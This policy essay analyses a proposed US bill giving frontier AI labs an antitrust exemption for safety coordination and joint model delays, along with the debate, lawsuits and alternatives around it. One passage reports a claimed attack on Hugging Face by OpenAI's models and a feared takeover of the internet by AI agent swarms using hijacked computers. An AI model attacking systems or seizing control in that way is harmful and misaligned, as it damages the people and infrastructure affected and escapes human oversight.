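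Banks's release also does not mention joint delays. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) does, and it names the FMF as one of the bodies through which companies could coordinate. Google is the only frontier developer it lists as an endorser. The supporters quoted in the two releases talk about sharing information and coordinating against threats, but none mentions holding back a model, so their endorsements are weak evidence of support for joint delays, the more controversial half of the bill.

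Congress does not appear to have passed the Act by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. It is unclear whether any version of the exemption survived. Congress was still working on the bill on 3 December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering adding chip controls to it.

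### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made joint delay the centre of the debate with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a warning. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

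He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to providing at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises the antitrust problems. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei thought certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law, and the next day the company's policy chief said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

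On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking triple damages. They alleged that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly, which made subscriptions less valuable. They did not claim that the safety fears were fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The Supreme Court distinguished capture from collusion in the same way in the railroad case.

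The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. An essay proposing a slowdown, even with a friendly reply from a rival, is not enough to prove an agreement, because each company may decide on its own to slow down. The weeks of joint work are better evidence, but the plaintiffs will need to show that the companies agreed to limit something, not just that they discussed safety.

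Amodei moved closer to regulation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself. If Congress set those limits, the companies would not need an antitrust exemption to obey them. Critics would then have less reason to worry about collusion and more reason to watch how the companies influenced the law.

### Who objects to an exemption

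Hanley and Rao (2026) object to an antitrust exemption for safety talks between AI companies, but not to the talks themselves. The summary of their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and promises a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. If the companies can hold useful talks under existing law, the case for an exemption is much weaker.

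The conservative commentator Erick Erickson also objects to the talks. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), he cites Amodei's remark that it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the government mediated or enabled the companies' discussions. Erickson infers that Amodei knew the discussions would otherwise violate the Sherman Act. The remark is weak evidence of a bad motive, since a company with an honest plan would also ask for legal protection before discussing release dates with its rivals.

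Erickson makes a better point about liability, which Amodei's essay does not mention. Unlike the fixed cost of an audit, liability grows with the harm a product does. It also gives each company a reason to be careful without any agreement among competitors. But it works poorly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also said that METR, the kind of outside evaluator Amodei had in mind, was entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. Choosing another evaluator can resolve his complaint about METR, and that complaint does not show that a slowdown would be a cartel.

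Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be left in charge of ensuring that AI is safe, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). The Act would do little to address his concern. Any two companies, including small ones, could use the exemption, but they would not have to admit a third or tell it what they had agreed.

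In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The leading company has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position, even if its fears are sincere.

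Federal enforcers have also been unsympathetic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The two requests can be consistent, because an exemption could cover the years before a law takes effect. Ferguson's suspicion would be more justified if the companies still wanted the exemption after Congress had set the limits itself. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had spoken of a narrow waiver.

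### An exemption, guidance or neither

The Just Security article discloses that its writers developed a similar proposal at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, so they have a stake in the Act. They argue that researchers who find a dangerous flaw may need to contact their counterparts at other companies quickly, while the government often takes months to say whether it would object to a collaboration. Startups have fewer lawyers and may find the delay even harder to manage.

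In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. The main examples are joint safety testing, information-sharing and the pooling of resources, none of which requires companies to hold back a product. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers the harder case of a coordinated pause and warns that antitrust law might prevent it.

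The government created part of the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors at the end of the Biden administration. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies asked in February for comments on new guidance. They had not issued any guidance for AI security when the Just Security article appeared.

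Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted in November would rather have guidance than an exemption. One suggested that the agencies reply promptly to companies that describe a plan and ask whether it is lawful. The same expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The respondents were anonymous and the Chamber did not say how many there were, so these are informed opinions rather than survey results. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks the companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

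The Act's supporters reply that guidance cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. They cite cybersecurity, where the agencies said in April 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of threat information. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. That exemption is a strong precedent for letting labs share evidence of distillation but a much weaker one for joint delays, because it lets companies tell each other about attacks and help each other respond, not agree to sell less.

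Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that states also have the authority to permit safety coordination. Federal antitrust law lets a state replace competition with its own policy if it states the policy clearly and actively supervises the companies. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California scheme that kept raisins off the market to support their price. Active supervision by a state would be a stronger safeguard than the Act's one-off notice, but one state would then help set the pace of AI development for the whole country.

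### Three labs hold back a model for 60 days

Suppose three labs each finish a model that finds software flaws far better than anything on sale. They notify the Justice Department and agree to hold the models back for 60 days so that hospitals, banks and others can repair their systems.

The labs lose two months of extra revenue, but they keep selling their older models and none of them loses customers to the other two. Hospitals gain if they use the time well. Businesses that would have used the new models for harmless work have to wait, and so do startups that build products on them. A developer outside the agreement, such as Cohere, gains two months to catch up. Companies outside a cartel often benefit in this way, so being left out of the delay itself would not hurt Gomez's business. If the labs give a few large customers early access, those customers gain the most.

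The delay benefits the public only if it prevents more expected damage than customers lose by waiting. Suppose customers would lose $1 billion in benefits, and an immediate release would carry a 2% chance of a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. If the repairs reduce that chance to 0.5%, they prevent an expected $1.5 billion of damage and the delay is worthwhile. If they reduce it only to 1.5%, they prevent an expected $0.5 billion and the delay does more harm than good. Under the Act, the companies could have a complete defence in both cases, because they would have to prove their purpose but not that the benefits exceeded the cost to customers.

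| What could go wrong | Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The labs exaggerate the risk to protect sales of their older models | They must prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose | Somebody has to take them to court |
| Everyone finishes the repairs on day 20, but the labs wait until day 60 | The same burden of proof | The labs do not have to report progress |
| The labs extend the delay to 120 days | They must give notice of its scope in advance | They can send another notice and need no approval |
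| The labs agree on launch prices | The ban on price-fixing still applies | Regular private meetings make such a deal easier to hide |
| The labs use one another's test results to plan products | They must have internal controls | Employees cannot unlearn what they have read |
| The delay is sincere but costs more than it is worth | None | A court would not weigh the cost to customers |

Making the labs prove their defence is the best protection against the abuse critics fear most, which is labs raising a false alarm to protect profits. Internal messages about sales targets could defeat that defence. Customers have the strongest reason to look for such messages because they could win triple damages, but they may never learn that the labs agreed to wait. The Justice Department would know from the labs' notices, so much would depend on how closely it read them.

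A delay also works only if nearly every developer with a comparable model takes part. If a fourth company releases one on day five, attackers can use that instead, and the three labs lose customers for little benefit. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compares the idea to the oil exporters' cartel and doubts that it will happen, partly because Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part. A holdout like Meta would protect customers from a cartel, but it would also defeat a worthwhile delay.

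Congress could close the largest gaps and still allow joint delays by limiting their length, requiring the Justice Department to approve any extension, and having each notice published once the models are on sale. By then the notice would be of little use to attackers, and customers could find out why they had waited and sue if the reason was false.
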